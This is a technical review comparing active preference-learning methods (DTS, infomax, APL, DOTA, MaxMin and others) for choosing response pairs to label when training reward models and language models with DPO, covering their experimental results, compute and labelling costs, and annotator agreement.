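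- *Cumulative regret* adds up the shortfall of every option that the learner tries.
- *Simple regret* is the shortfall of the one option that the learner recommends at the end.

When doctors test treatments for a severe disease, cumulative regret matters because each patient in the trial needs a good treatment. When a company tests formulas for a skin cream before selling one, only the quality of the final product matters.

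Low cumulative regret does guarantee a reasonable final choice. If the learner picks its recommendation at random from all the options it has tried, counting repeats, the expected simple regret after $n$ rounds is the expected cumulative regret divided by $n$. But Bubeck and colleagues prove that very low cumulative regret also limits how fast simple regret can fall. If a learner keeps its expected cumulative regret below a constant times $\varepsilon(n)$ on every problem, then for at least one ordering of the options

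$$\mathbb{E}[\text{simple regret}] \geq \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best option and the next best, and $D$ is a constant that depends on the problem. For the best low-regret rules, $\varepsilon(n)$ is $\log n$, and the right side becomes a power of $n$, such as $1/n^2$. Trying every option equally often and recommending the one with the best average makes simple regret fall exponentially.

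Low regret can produce weak training pairs because a low-regret rule soon stops trying options that look poor, and early bad luck can make the best option one of them. Suppose the best option succeeds half the time, and the rule has tried it only ten times in the first 1,000 rounds. The chance that it failed all ten times is about 1 in 1,000. A learner that divides those rounds equally among ten options tries it 100 times, and the chance that it fails every time is about 1 in $10^{30}$.

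This advantage can take a very long time to appear. Bubeck and colleagues bound the chance that equal exploration recommends an option that trails the best by 0.1. With 30 options, this bound takes about 9,000 rounds to fall below 5 per cent. A low-regret rule soon concentrates on the strongest options, so it can do better over a moderate number of rounds. In their simulations with 20 options, equal exploration did not overtake the low-regret rule within the range they plotted. They say their lower bound should be read as a statement about very large $n$.

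The two goals can also be combined. *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret* (2024) gives an algorithm for ordinary bandits that identifies the best option with a chosen level of confidence, at close to the lowest possible cumulative regret when that level is very high. In a dueling bandit, the learner can keep its current favourite in one position and test challengers in the other. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, use this to find the best of $N$ options while limiting total weak regret. The number of comparisons needed and the weak regret both grow only in proportion to $N$. Under their version of strong regret, testing a challenger always adds regret, because the only comparison that adds none is the best option against itself.

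The theorem by Bubeck and colleagues is a reason to separate the two goals, but it doesn't explain the poor results of DTS and MaxMinLCB. It applies to repeated trials of a fixed set of options, whereas the labelling loop collects one comparison from each pool. Simple regret also measures the quality of a chosen response, not of a model trained on the comparisons. Neural-ADB, which is designed for low simple regret on the worst prompt, would still choose A and B in the example.

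### When is low regret the right goal?

Finding the best response requires comparing good responses with each other. Verma and colleagues built Neural-ADB on this argument. A test that Wang and Ding use shows how many comparisons this can take. It compares two options repeatedly until the winner's share is far enough from one half to rule out a tie. If the test allows a 5 per cent chance of error and the results match the Bradley-Terry probabilities, it needs about 20 comparisons to establish that A is better than E, and about 1,700 to establish that A is better than B. To find the best response, a learner therefore has to use most of its labels on A and B, since the other three are easy to rule out.

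Small differences in quality among the best responses matter if the developer will use the reward model to pick the best of 100. A reward model trained on DTS's pairs scored lower on RewardBench 2 than one trained on random pairs, but most of that benchmark tests whether a model can find the one good response among bad ones, so it is a poor test of whether DTS helps to separate excellent responses from good ones.

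Regret also matters when the annotators are users. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* that ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and prompts them to pick the better one.

Liu and colleagues therefore use the simplified DTS when the annotators are users. For paid annotators, their method chooses the first response in the same way, but the second is the response whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain. In the example, if the scores follow independent normal distributions, the annotator version pairs A with B when A scores highest in the first draw, and B with D when B scores highest. The expected DPO push for B and D is 0.40.

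Liu and colleagues compared these two rules with pure uncertainty sampling while training Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model supplied the labels and always gave the same answer for a given pair. The version for users chose the best responses during training, and uncertainty sampling chose the worst. But the version for annotators improved its trained model fastest, followed by uncertainty sampling and then the version for users. They suggest that two similarly good responses produce smaller gradients, so the model learns less from them. They didn't measure this separately from the effect of poorer exploration, but the experiment shows the conflict between serving users well now and training a better model.

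Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, seek a compromise for live systems. They argue that people who repeatedly see two unhelpful answers have little reason to keep trusting the product, however much the learner gains. They score each response by its chance of beating the best one available, and count only the better response in each pair. Their constraint requires the running total at every point to be at least $1-\alpha$ times what an existing, trusted system would have achieved.

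When the next comparison might break this constraint, the algorithm pairs the trusted system's response with an informative alternative. In tests on synthetic problems, the algorithm met the constraint in every round, while the version without the constraint broke it early in nearly all settings. The constrained version had moderately higher regret.

Their constraint would even allow a user to see A and E together, since A alone satisfies it. Their algorithm would not choose that pair, because it only considers partners that could still be the best response. A developer who wants large quality gaps from live users could drop this limit on partners, but then half the answers those users read might be bad.

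## Why do other experiments favour different rules, or find no benefit?

When Melikidze and colleagues trained models with DPO, pairs chosen by DTS and infomax gave worse results than random pairs. But Dwaracherla and colleagues needed about a tenth as many labels with DTS as with random selection. Asghari and colleagues, whose team shares three members with Dwaracherla's, also report a tenfold reduction in labels, using a method that includes infomax. Liu and colleagues got their best results with a mixture of the two rules. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection.

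The experiments differ in where the candidates came from, what the labels were used to train and how the researchers measured success, so a rule can do well in one experiment and poorly in another without the results contradicting each other.

### Picking the best of 100 responses

Dwaracherla and colleagues trained only a reward model, leaving the language model unchanged. To test a reward model, they had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts and, for each prompt, kept the response that the reward model scored highest. The simulator then gave the probability that a person would prefer this response to a single ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

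They compared DTS and infomax with two simpler methods. Passive exploration, their name for random selection, labels two ordinary samples from the language model. Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high predicted scores but ignores uncertainty.

DTS gave the best results, averaged over five runs. With about 3,000 labels, it matched what random selection achieved with 30,000. It also clearly beat Boltzmann exploration, so its success can't come only from choosing responses with high predicted scores.

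Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind DTS. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information about responses that had no chance of being the best. The training set-up may have widened the gap, because the reward model trained only on the latest 3,200 pairs, or 100 rounds of labels. By late in the experiment, infomax's reward model was therefore learning only from its recent choices. If many of those involved poor responses, few of the 3,200 pairs could help the model tell good responses apart.

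One test prompt illustrates what DTS gains from its uncertainty estimates. The simulator preferred one of two responses 57.5 per cent of the time, and the DTS reward model finished with them in the right order, while the Boltzmann reward model did not. The DTS model had also ranked them wrongly at some points in training, but its confidence interval still included the right order, and later labels corrected the mistake.

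Dwaracherla and colleagues also tried a version of Boltzmann exploration that can pair the response predicted to score highest with a nearly random one. This should widen the quality gap between the two responses, but it didn't improve results. A wider gap apparently didn't particularly help a reward model that has to pick the best of 100 responses.

### A tenfold saving with several causes

Asghari and colleagues trained a language model as well as a reward model. They used 200,000 prompts for training and compared four methods:

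- Offline training labels random pairs from the starting model, fits a reward model to all the labels, and only then trains the language model.
- Periodic training does the same after every 25,600 labels, each time collecting new responses from the latest model and retraining from the start.
- Online training updates both models after every 64 labels. The annotator compares two random responses out of 16 new ones.
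- Information-directed exploration is online training in which infomax picks the pair.

Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues say that online training and the choice of pairs each bring enormous gains, but they report a figure only for the two combined.

When training moves from offline to online, the responses come from the current model, the language model trains on best-versus-worst pairs instead of random ones, and the update rule changes. The two online methods share all these changes, so comparing them is the fairest test of pair selection. Infomax performed better in that comparison. Its reward model also had a larger output head, but the researchers found that a larger head did not help the other methods.

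The much-quoted 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ in the curve $1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$ to each method's win rate after $n$ labels, then extended both curves. On these curves, their method with 1 million labels matches offline training with 1 billion. One billion is 5,000 times as many labels as offline training received in their experiments, so small errors in the fitted curves could greatly change the projected gain.

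#### The pairs that train the language model

Only a quarter of the pairs used to train the language model are labelled. For each labelled prompt, the model trains on the labelled pair and on a pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. It then gets a new prompt with 16 more responses and no label, and trains on the highest against the lowest and the second highest against the second lowest.

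Even for the labelled pair, the annotator's answer affects the language model only through the reward model. Let $p$ be the reward model's probability that $y$ beats $y'$. Asghari and colleagues use every pair in both orders, which together change the weights in the direction

$$\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big]+\varepsilon\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big]$$

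where $\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes $y$ more likely. (This leaves out a penalty for moving away from a running average of earlier weights.) The first term favours one response over the other, with the same factor $p-\tfrac12$ as the expected DPO push at the start of training. The second term, which they call an affirmative nudge, makes both responses slightly more likely. Without it, the model's win rate collapsed after some number of batches unless they lowered the learning rate.

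If both pools looked like the five responses in the example, infomax would select C and D for labelling, with a push of 0.23. The other three pairs would be A and E twice, with a push of 0.48 each time, and B and D, with a push of 0.40. The labelled pair would supply only about a seventh of the total push. Asghari and colleagues therefore use infomax to train the reward model and best-versus-worst selection to train the language model.

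### A mixture of DTS and uncertainty sampling

Liu and colleagues' system, SEA (sample-efficient alignment), draws 20 responses from the current version of the language model and has a budget of 50,000 labels. In its main tests, SEA uses its rule for paid annotators, which pairs a DTS choice with the most uncertain opponent.

SEA beat online training on unselected pairs for Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and it reached the same win rates with a fifth to half as many labels.

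Pair selection accounts for only part of this saving. After the first 1,000 labels, about 30 per cent of SEA's training batches used labels from its own reward-model ensemble, which needed no outside labeller. In a test on the 1-billion-parameter model, active selection helped even without these extra labels, and adding them helped further. Active selection also brought a much larger improvement with DPO than with IPO or SLiC, which stops pushing two responses apart once the preferred one leads by a fixed margin. Melikidze and colleagues likewise found larger differences between rules with DPO than with the alternatives.

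Liu and colleagues also built a version of Dwaracherla and colleagues' design, in which a reward model picks from the responses of a fixed language model. This version stopped improving once the reward model had converged, because the fixed model never produced better responses to pick from.

### Why active preference learning may have stopped helping

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) introduced active preference learning (APL), the method that Oh and colleagues later tested. APL gets its predictions from the DPO-trained model, without a separate reward model.

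1. Draw a few thousand prompts at random and have the current model write two responses to each.
2. Compute the difference between the two scores implied by DPO.
3. Have GPT-4 label the 128 pairs with the largest difference, in either direction.
4. Retrain from the starting model on all the labels so far.

A second version starts with four or eight times as many prompts and first keeps those with the highest entropy, where the model's own responses are least predictable. Each prompt has only two responses, so both versions choose which prompts to label, not which two responses to take from a larger pool.

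Muldrew and colleagues tested APL on models with about 800 million parameters, trained to write positive film reviews and to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives win rates averaged over nine runs, against the untrained model for reviews and human summaries for Reddit posts.

| Task | Labels | Random | Largest difference | Entropy, then difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
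| Film reviews | 256 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews | 768 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Reddit summaries | 128 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The methods hardly differ at 128 labels because, before any training, the implied scores say nothing about what the annotator prefers.

#### A large predicted difference is not a large quality gap

APL, DRTS and DeltaUCB all select for a large predicted difference, but APL takes the prediction from the model that will train on the pair, while DRTS and DeltaUCB take it from a separate reward model. This changes what the model can learn from the pair.

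The expected DPO gradient is proportional to $q-p$, where $q$ is the trained model's predicted probability that the annotator prefers a given response and $p$ is the actual probability. If the model's implied score for that response is two points higher than for the other, $q$ is 0.88. The expected gradient is then zero if the annotator also prefers that response 88 per cent of the time. The size of $q-p$ is 0.38 if the annotator has no preference, and 0.76 if the annotator prefers the other response 88 per cent of the time. A large score difference is therefore useful only if the model is often confidently wrong.

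Muldrew and colleagues designed APL to select pairs whose implied scores are far apart. When they checked the selected pairs, they found many that the model had ranked confidently but wrongly. APL's advantage should therefore fade as a model's confident predictions become more reliable. Ji and colleagues' ADPO instead requests labels only when the implied scores are close.

Liu and colleagues found that APL learned much faster than online training on unselected pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model, but at almost the same rate with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. When they used GPT-4o-mini as the annotator instead of their reward model, APL led at first and then fell behind.

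#### Random selection on newer models

Oh and colleagues tested the entropy-then-difference version of APL on four newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They used prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and trained with online DPO for 625 steps. They measured each trained model's win rate against its starting version, with three runs per setting. They also measured the change in its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks.

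Their results cover 27 combinations of model, prompts and judge. This table counts how often each method had the higher average win rate.

| Judge | Random higher | APL higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 4 | 5 |
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 7 | 2 |
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | 0 | 3 |
| All | 17 | 10 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that APL brings little or no benefit, but their results with the GPT-5 judges look worse than that. Random selection led every time, by 3 to 19 percentage points. With GPT-5 itself as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 54.7 per cent of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0 per cent after APL, so APL left it no better than before.

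They suggest that modern models have already learned most of what they need and that responses from the current model are informative enough without selection. More reliable implied scores would also explain the result, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

#### Does APL prevent collapse?

APL did seem to protect Gemma 2B on the harmlessness prompts. With Beaver as the judge, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points after training on random pairs but stayed level after training on pairs chosen by APL. With DeBERTa as the judge, it fell by 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 points with APL. These results led Oh and colleagues to suggest that APL may make training more stable when a model is prone to collapse.

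This rests on very few runs. The 9.6-point loss has a standard deviation of 15.9, about what we would see if one of the three runs lost nearly 30 points and the other two lost almost nothing. APL also didn't always prevent collapse. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with APL. One of the three APL cases was a Llama model that did not collapse with random pairs.

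A collapsed model can still have a high win rate. In one example with Gemma 2B and Beaver, the average response was initially 206 characters long, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The win rate had nevertheless risen above 70 per cent. An empty response is never harmful, so a safety reward model may well score it above a flawed answer. Win rates from the weaker judges are therefore poor evidence for either method.

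Oh and colleagues describe APL as uncertainty-based, but neither of its steps measures epistemic uncertainty about scores. A prompt with many good answers can have high entropy even if the model predicts exactly which ones people prefer. Their result is therefore weak evidence about DTS or infomax, which depend on an ensemble.

Whether active selection helps can depend on how the selector estimates uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random selection under five methods of estimating uncertainty in a reward model. Active selection led to significantly better preference predictions with three methods, including an ensemble. It matched random selection with a fourth, based on a Kalman filter, and failed to beat it with dropout, which switches off random units.

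### The designs side by side

| Study | Candidates | What the labels train | Measure of success | Annotator | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 from one fixed model | A reward model | Win rate of the response it picks from 100 | Simulator with random variation | DTS |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 from the current model | A reward model, which trains the language model | Win rate of the language model | Simulator with random variation | Infomax |
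| Liu and colleagues | 20 from the current model | A language model and a reward-model ensemble | Win rate of the language model | Mainly a reward model with fixed answers | DTS for the first response, the most uncertain opponent for the second |
| Muldrew and colleagues | 2 from the current model, for thousands of prompts | A language model | Win rate of the language model | GPT-4 | Largest predicted difference, with or without entropy |
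| Oh and colleagues | Several from the current model | A language model | Win rate and benchmark accuracy | Reward models or GPT-5 | None overall; random with GPT-5 judges |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30, from models of very different strength | A language model and a separate reward model | Benchmarks | Qwen 3 235B with fixed scores | Best-versus-worst rules for DPO |

Any two of these experiments differ in more than one way, so comparing them can rule out some explanations for their different results but can't prove the cause.

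### Does it depend on what the labels are for?

Dwaracherla and colleagues' test favours DTS because the result depends on telling the top responses apart, and DTS uses its labels on comparisons among them. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 responses is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while a random one of the top ten is 1.7 above. A reward model that can find the top ten but not rank them therefore picks a response that is on average 0.8 standard deviations below the best. Early in training, the reward model can't yet find the top ten, so labels on all kinds of responses help, which fits infomax's early lead.

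DPO instead trains the language model directly on the labelled pair. The best evidence that this matters is Liu and colleagues' comparison of rules, in which the model trained on pairs chosen by DTS improved most slowly.

The purpose of the labels doesn't fully explain why the experiments disagree. Melikidze and colleagues' reward models also did worse with DTS's pairs than with random ones, though on a benchmark that rarely tests the order of the top responses.

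A rule can help with picking the best response without concentrating on the top responses. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, report that their approach, which labels near-ties wherever they occur, also beat earlier methods at picking the best of several responses.

### Does it depend on the spread of quality in the pool?

Randomly paired responses from a single model are often nearly identical. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance in its preference probability was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral". In a pool like this, infomax can beat random selection just by avoiding pairs whose responses mean the same thing.

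Melikidze and colleagues drew each pool of responses from 30 models, so even random pairs differ a good deal. Infomax chose pairs from these pools that were closer in quality than random ones. The same rule may therefore increase the contrast between responses in one pool and reduce it in another, which would help explain why Infomax did better than random selection for one team and worse for the other.

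A large enough pool of responses from one model can still include bad ones, even when random pairs have similar scores. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that their simulator gave the same label twice for about 62 per cent of queries. If those queries resemble random pairs and scores in a pool are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.9 points. The best and worst of 100 responses would then be more than four points apart, which is wider than the gap between A and E. With 16 responses, they would be about three points apart.

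This matters for DRTS and DeltaUCB, which none of the other teams tested. DRTS's gain almost disappeared when Melikidze and colleagues removed the weak models from their pool without drawing more samples from the rest. DRTS might therefore fail with responses from a single strong model, though drawing 100 responses from that model might restore the gap. The worst of them could still be too abnormal to be useful, as Xiao and colleagues found with up to 200.

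DTS produced weak training pairs both for Liu and colleagues, who drew all their responses from one model, and for Melikidze and colleagues, who drew theirs from 30 models. The spread of the pool therefore doesn't explain the results for DTS.

Oh and colleagues argue that selection is unnecessary when the responses come from the current model. That doesn't explain their result, because Asghari and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also used such responses and found that selection helped. The selection rule seems a more likely reason for the difference.

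### Is the labelled pair also the training pair?

In most of these experiments, the language model trains on the same pairs that the annotator compared, so each pair is meant to improve both the selector's estimates and the language model. C and D work well for improving the estimates, and A and E work well for improving the language model.

Asghari and colleagues use infomax to choose labels that improve the reward model, then use the reward model to find pairs with a clear difference for training the language model. This would explain how infomax could work well for them and badly for Melikidze and colleagues, whose infomax pairs produced decent reward models but very weak DPO models.

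Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the language model directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than online training with a reward model. This supports separating the two purposes, although a reward model also has the advantage of scoring any number of new responses without more labels.

Liu and colleagues' results show that the separation isn't always necessary. They trained their language model on the labelled pairs, and it still improved faster with uncertainty sampling than with DTS. Their best rule compromises within each pair by choosing a first response that is probably good and a second that is informative.

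A direct test would use one set of infomax labels to train two language models with DPO. The first would train on the labelled pairs, and the second on the best and worst responses according to a reward model fitted to the same labels. If the second did much better, infomax's poor results would come mainly from training on the labelled pairs, not from the labels themselves. None of these teams reports such a test, but Melikidze and colleagues have already generated 30 responses per prompt, which would be enough to run it.

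## What does each rule cost, and how reliable are the labels it buys?

Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating those 30 responses for each of the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts took 600 GPU hours, scoring them took another 600, and running the selection loop took 32. (One GPU hour is one graphics processor working for an hour.) They scored every response in advance to test many rules on the same pools. A developer using only one rule can skip most of that scoring, though how much depends on the rule.

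### What the annotator has to judge

The last column of this table assumes that the annotator can only compare two responses at a time and never makes a mistake.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Comparisons per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 30 | 43 |
| UltraFeedback recipe | 4 | 3 |
| Random, infomax, DTS, MaxMinLCB, DRTS, DeltaUCB | 2 | 1 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 0 |

Finding both the best and the worst of 30 responses takes 43 comparisons:

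1. Split the responses into 15 pairs and compare each pair (15 comparisons).
2. Find the best of the 15 winners (14 comparisons).
3. Find the worst of the 15 losers (14 comparisons).

Fully ranking thirty responses would take at least 108 comparisons, because there are about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ possible orders and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain.

Annotators make mistakes, so the best response may lose its first comparison and drop out. This does MaxMin little harm, because the response that beat it is usually good too.

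### From GPU hours to dollars

If every response takes the same time to generate and the same time to score, Melikidze and colleagues' estimates come to 1.2 GPU seconds to generate each response and 1.2 to score it. An active rule such as DRTS takes all 600 GPU hours of generation and the 32 hours of selection, but only 40 hours of scoring, because the judge scores only 2 of every 30 responses.

The table compares three kinds of annotator. The first is the judge that Melikidze and colleagues used. The second is a judge that costs 15 times as much, because theirs ran roughly 15 times slower when it reasoned before giving a score. The third is a person who charges $1 per comparison, with GPU time at $2 an hour. Both prices are illustrative.

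| Method | Fast judge, GPU hours | Slow judge, GPU hours | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | 40 | 40 | $80 |
| Random pairs | 80 | 640 | $60,100 |
| Active rule, one-sixth of the prompts | 112 | 205 | $10,200 |
| UltraFeedback recipe | 160 | 1,280 | $180,200 |
| Active rule, all prompts | 672 | 1,232 | $61,300 |
| MaxMin | 1,200 | 9,600 | $2.58 million |

With the fast judge, which takes 2.4 GPU seconds to label a pair, random pairs are cheaper than an active rule, even when the active rule uses only one-sixth of the prompts. The active rule becomes cheaper once a label costs more than about a quarter of a cent, the price of about 4.7 GPU seconds. Human labels cost far more than that, and so do some labels from commercial models. The Tülu 3 developers paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o scores, or 3.7 cents per prompt.

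When both methods use all 60,000 prompts, the active rule costs about two cents more per label than random selection. This adds a lot to the price of a label from a fast judge but very little to the price of one from a person.

The one-sixth row applies only to DPO. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the original UltraFeedback data. Collecting that many pairs with an active rule would take 448 GPU hours with the fast judge, or cost about $40,800 with human annotators.

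#### Are all responses equally expensive?

Assuming equal compute per response is reasonable for scoring, since one judge reads everything, but poor for generation, because the pool's models range from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. The 15 smallest models hold only about 4 per cent of the pool's parameters. Some of the large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, so the small models' share of the compute is probably somewhat higher, but still low.

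This makes the pool of 15 small models look efficient, since DRTS kept about two-thirds of its gain after DPO when it chose only from that pool. The pool with the five largest and five smallest models kept more of the gain but would save less than its number of responses suggests, because it has a third of the full pool's responses but nearly three-quarters of its parameters.

#### The labels that tuning would need

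The calculation also leaves out tuning. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings for each rule that uses the ensemble. Each combination selects different pairs, but they had already scored every response, so they could label the extra pairs without any new scoring. A developer who repeated the search with human annotators on 10,000 prompts could need up to 120,000 labels, twice as many as random selection requires for the whole prompt set. In practice, the developer would have to use the published settings without checking them. All the experiments behind the paper, including tuning and failed runs, used about 200,000 GPU hours, roughly 160 times as many as building one dataset takes.

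### Running the selector

The selection loop accounts for 5 per cent of the active rule's cost on the full prompt set. It uses only about 1.9 GPU seconds per prompt because the large language model inside the selector stays fixed and each round trains just the 20 small heads.

Oh and colleagues measured a much larger relative increase in running time for APL, which brought no consistent benefit in their online DPO experiments. One cycle of collecting pairs and updating the model took 180.93 seconds with APL and 8.95 seconds with random selection, a 20.2-fold difference. APL has to generate responses to more prompts than it will use, then compute the entropy and the implied scores. Oh and colleagues don't report how long each step takes.

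The ratio is high partly because the random baseline is fast. If one cycle covers the batch of 64 pairs, APL adds about 2.7 GPU seconds per label, or 0.15 cents at $2 per GPU hour. That cost would hardly matter if people supplied the labels and the method worked. But the labels came from reward models and language models, and a developer with labels that cheap could collect more random pairs instead.

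Other ways of estimating uncertainty may reduce the overhead further. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* introduces a method that maintains a single estimate of a small set of numbers that control the whole network, along with the uncertainty in that estimate. Each new label updates the estimate directly, whereas an ensemble retrains all its members on all the data so far. The method ran much faster than the four alternatives in the paper, but the tests used simulated control tasks, not language models.

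#### Waiting for the labels

A selector that learns from each batch has to wait for the labels before it can choose the next one. At 64 prompts per batch, 60,000 prompts take 938 rounds. If annotators return one batch a day, labeling takes more than two and a half years. Using one-sixth of the prompts cuts this to about five months. Random selection avoids the wait between batches because the developer can send out every pair on the first day.

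Bigger batches would save time. Ten rounds of 1,000 pairs would take ten days, but the selector would choose each batch using older information. Melo and colleagues argue that large-scale labelling has to happen in parallel anyway, though large batches also worsen the problem of near-repeats, which they found with BALD. Taking only one pair from each prompt prevents repeated prompts, but a whole batch can still consist of pairs whose responses differ in the same way.

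Melikidze and colleagues used batches of 64 in every experiment, so we don't know how much worse DRTS or DeltaUCB would perform with batches of 1,000. I suspect the loss would be modest for both rules after the first few rounds, because their selector starts from a good reward model and finding a very bad response doesn't require up-to-date estimates. Infomax depends more on having uncertainty estimates that reflect the latest labels.

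### Can a developer generate fewer responses?

For an active rule with the fast judge, generation is about 90 per cent of the cost. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOTA, a method that reduces the generation cost by choosing prompts before the model has written any responses.

1. Generate pairs of responses for a random 3 per cent of the prompts. Use them to train an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, so that a prompt's numbers resemble those of the prompt and its responses together.
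2. Sort all the prompts into clusters with similar numbers. One dataset gave 125 clusters.
3. Pick the cluster with the highest optimistic value, take some of its prompts, and have the current model write two responses to each.
4. Have a reward model label each pair, then update the cluster's value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until 30 per cent of the prompts have pairs. Train the model on those pairs and start the next of three iterations.

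The value of a cluster is the average of what Zhang and colleagues call *preference perplexity*,

$$\log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

plus a bonus for clusters that the method has rarely tried. Preference perplexity is high when the model is more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. The developer gets it almost for free, since the model computes both probabilities while writing.

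For Llama 3 8B, they measured the total computation in units of $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations.

| Training data in each iteration | Computation | Nine tests with fixed answers | Four open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% of prompts | 5.82 | 39.25 | 57.21 |
| DOTA, 30% of prompts | 5.97 | 42.79 | 61.88 |
| Generate for all prompts, keep the 30% with the highest preference perplexity | 10.80 | 42.74 | 61.77 |
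| All prompts | 19.80 | 42.43 | 61.95 |

DOTA matched the accuracy of training on all the prompts with less than a third of the computation. Random selection used just as little computation, so the useful result is DOTA's accuracy. The pattern was nearly the same for two Qwen 3 models.

The results support preference perplexity better than the theory behind it does. Zhang and colleagues update the reference model whenever the model in training drifts too far from it, and they show that this keeps the DPO gradient roughly proportional to the gradient of the expression above throughout training. They conclude that pairs with a higher value of the expression produce larger gradients. That doesn't follow, because the value of an expression doesn't determine the size of its gradient. The score may also be biased towards length. A text's probability is a product with one factor per token, so longer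 texts tend to have lower probabilities, and the score tends to be high when the preferred response is the longer of the two.

DOTA chooses prompts but picks the pairs at random, so a developer could in principle combine it with DRTS. Applying DRTS to 30 per cent of the prompts would take about 200 GPU hours with the fast judge. The two savings may overlap, though, because DRTS already gets most of its benefit from a fraction of the prompts.

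Melikidze and colleagues suggest choosing the models before generating any answers. A selector could learn which model is likely to give the best answer to a prompt and which the worst, and then only those two would generate answers. This would bring the compute needed for generation close to that of random pairs. They list the idea as a priority for future work and haven't tested it.

### How often do annotators agree?

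A cheap label is useful only if it is usually right. Melo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human annotators typically agreed with each other on 60 to 75 per cent of pairs.

We can use Bradley-Terry to see what that implies. If each annotator prefers the better response with probability $p$, two annotators agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If all pairs were equally hard, agreement of 60 to 75 per cent would mean that $p$ is between 72 and 85 per cent. The quality gap would then be about 1.0 to 1.8 points, similar to the gap between C and D or between D and E in the example. Real datasets mix easy and hard pairs, so agreement varies widely around the average.

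The next table gives the same calculation for the pairs that different rules choose with $\beta = 1$. A label counts as wrong if it favours the response with the lower mean score.

| Pair | Chosen by | Wrong labels | Two annotators agree | Majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Dueling-bandit rules | 43% | 51% | 39% |
| C and D | Infomax | 27% | 61% | 18% |
| Average of all ten pairs | Random selection | 16% | 76% | 9% |
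| B and E | DeltaUCB | 2% | 95% | 0.2% |
| A and E | MaxMin, usually DRTS | 2% | 96% | 0.1% |

Labels collected with the dueling-bandit rules cost the same as those collected with DRTS but are wrong more than 20 times as often. Some of the labels counted as wrong may come from people who have different tastes. In either case, the labels conflict, so the model in training gets less from each one.

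#### Consistent judges can still be wrong

A judge's labels can be fully consistent and still differ from people's. On AlpacaEval data, Melikidze and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators 62.7 per cent of the time. That rate is within the range for agreement between people, so much of the disagreement may come from the human annotators.

Using a slower judge that reasoned before scoring did not help. On about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the judge gave the preferred response the higher score 76.7 per cent of the time without reasoning and 73.5 per cent with it. After reasoning, the judge usually put all its probability on a single whole number, so it gave the two responses the same score in 11 per cent of cases.

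Benchmark accuracy is also an imperfect guide to label quality. A reward model from the Skywork series scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, well above the judge's 0.744. But when Melikidze and colleagues used its scores as labels in early experiments, the models they trained were much worse.

### A second label or a new pair?

If human labels are often wrong, a developer might buy several for each pair and take the majority. With three labels per pair, this cuts the error rate for C and D from 27 to 18 per cent, but for A and B only from 43 to 39 per cent (last column of the table above). A and E had almost no error to remove. Using three labels triples the cost, and it helps most when a single label is right about 79 per cent of the time.

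Labeling a new pair is usually a better use of money than buying a second label on the same pair. Under D-optimal design, the first label on C and D has a value of 0.45, and a second has a value of 0.31 because the first has already reduced the uncertainty. A similar pair from a new prompt still has a value of 0.45, and generating and selecting it adds only about two cents of computing to a $1 label.

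Relabelling makes more sense when prompts are scarce, as they may be in an expert field, or when a label looks accidental. Suppose an annotator records the wrong answer by accident 5 per cent of the time. For pairs like A and E, about 7 per cent of the labels will then favour E, and roughly three-quarters of those will be accidents. Checking only these surprising labels removes most of the errors and adds about 7 per cent to the labelling cost. But the developer never checks mistakes that match the selector's predictions, which could make it harder to discover that the selector is wrong.

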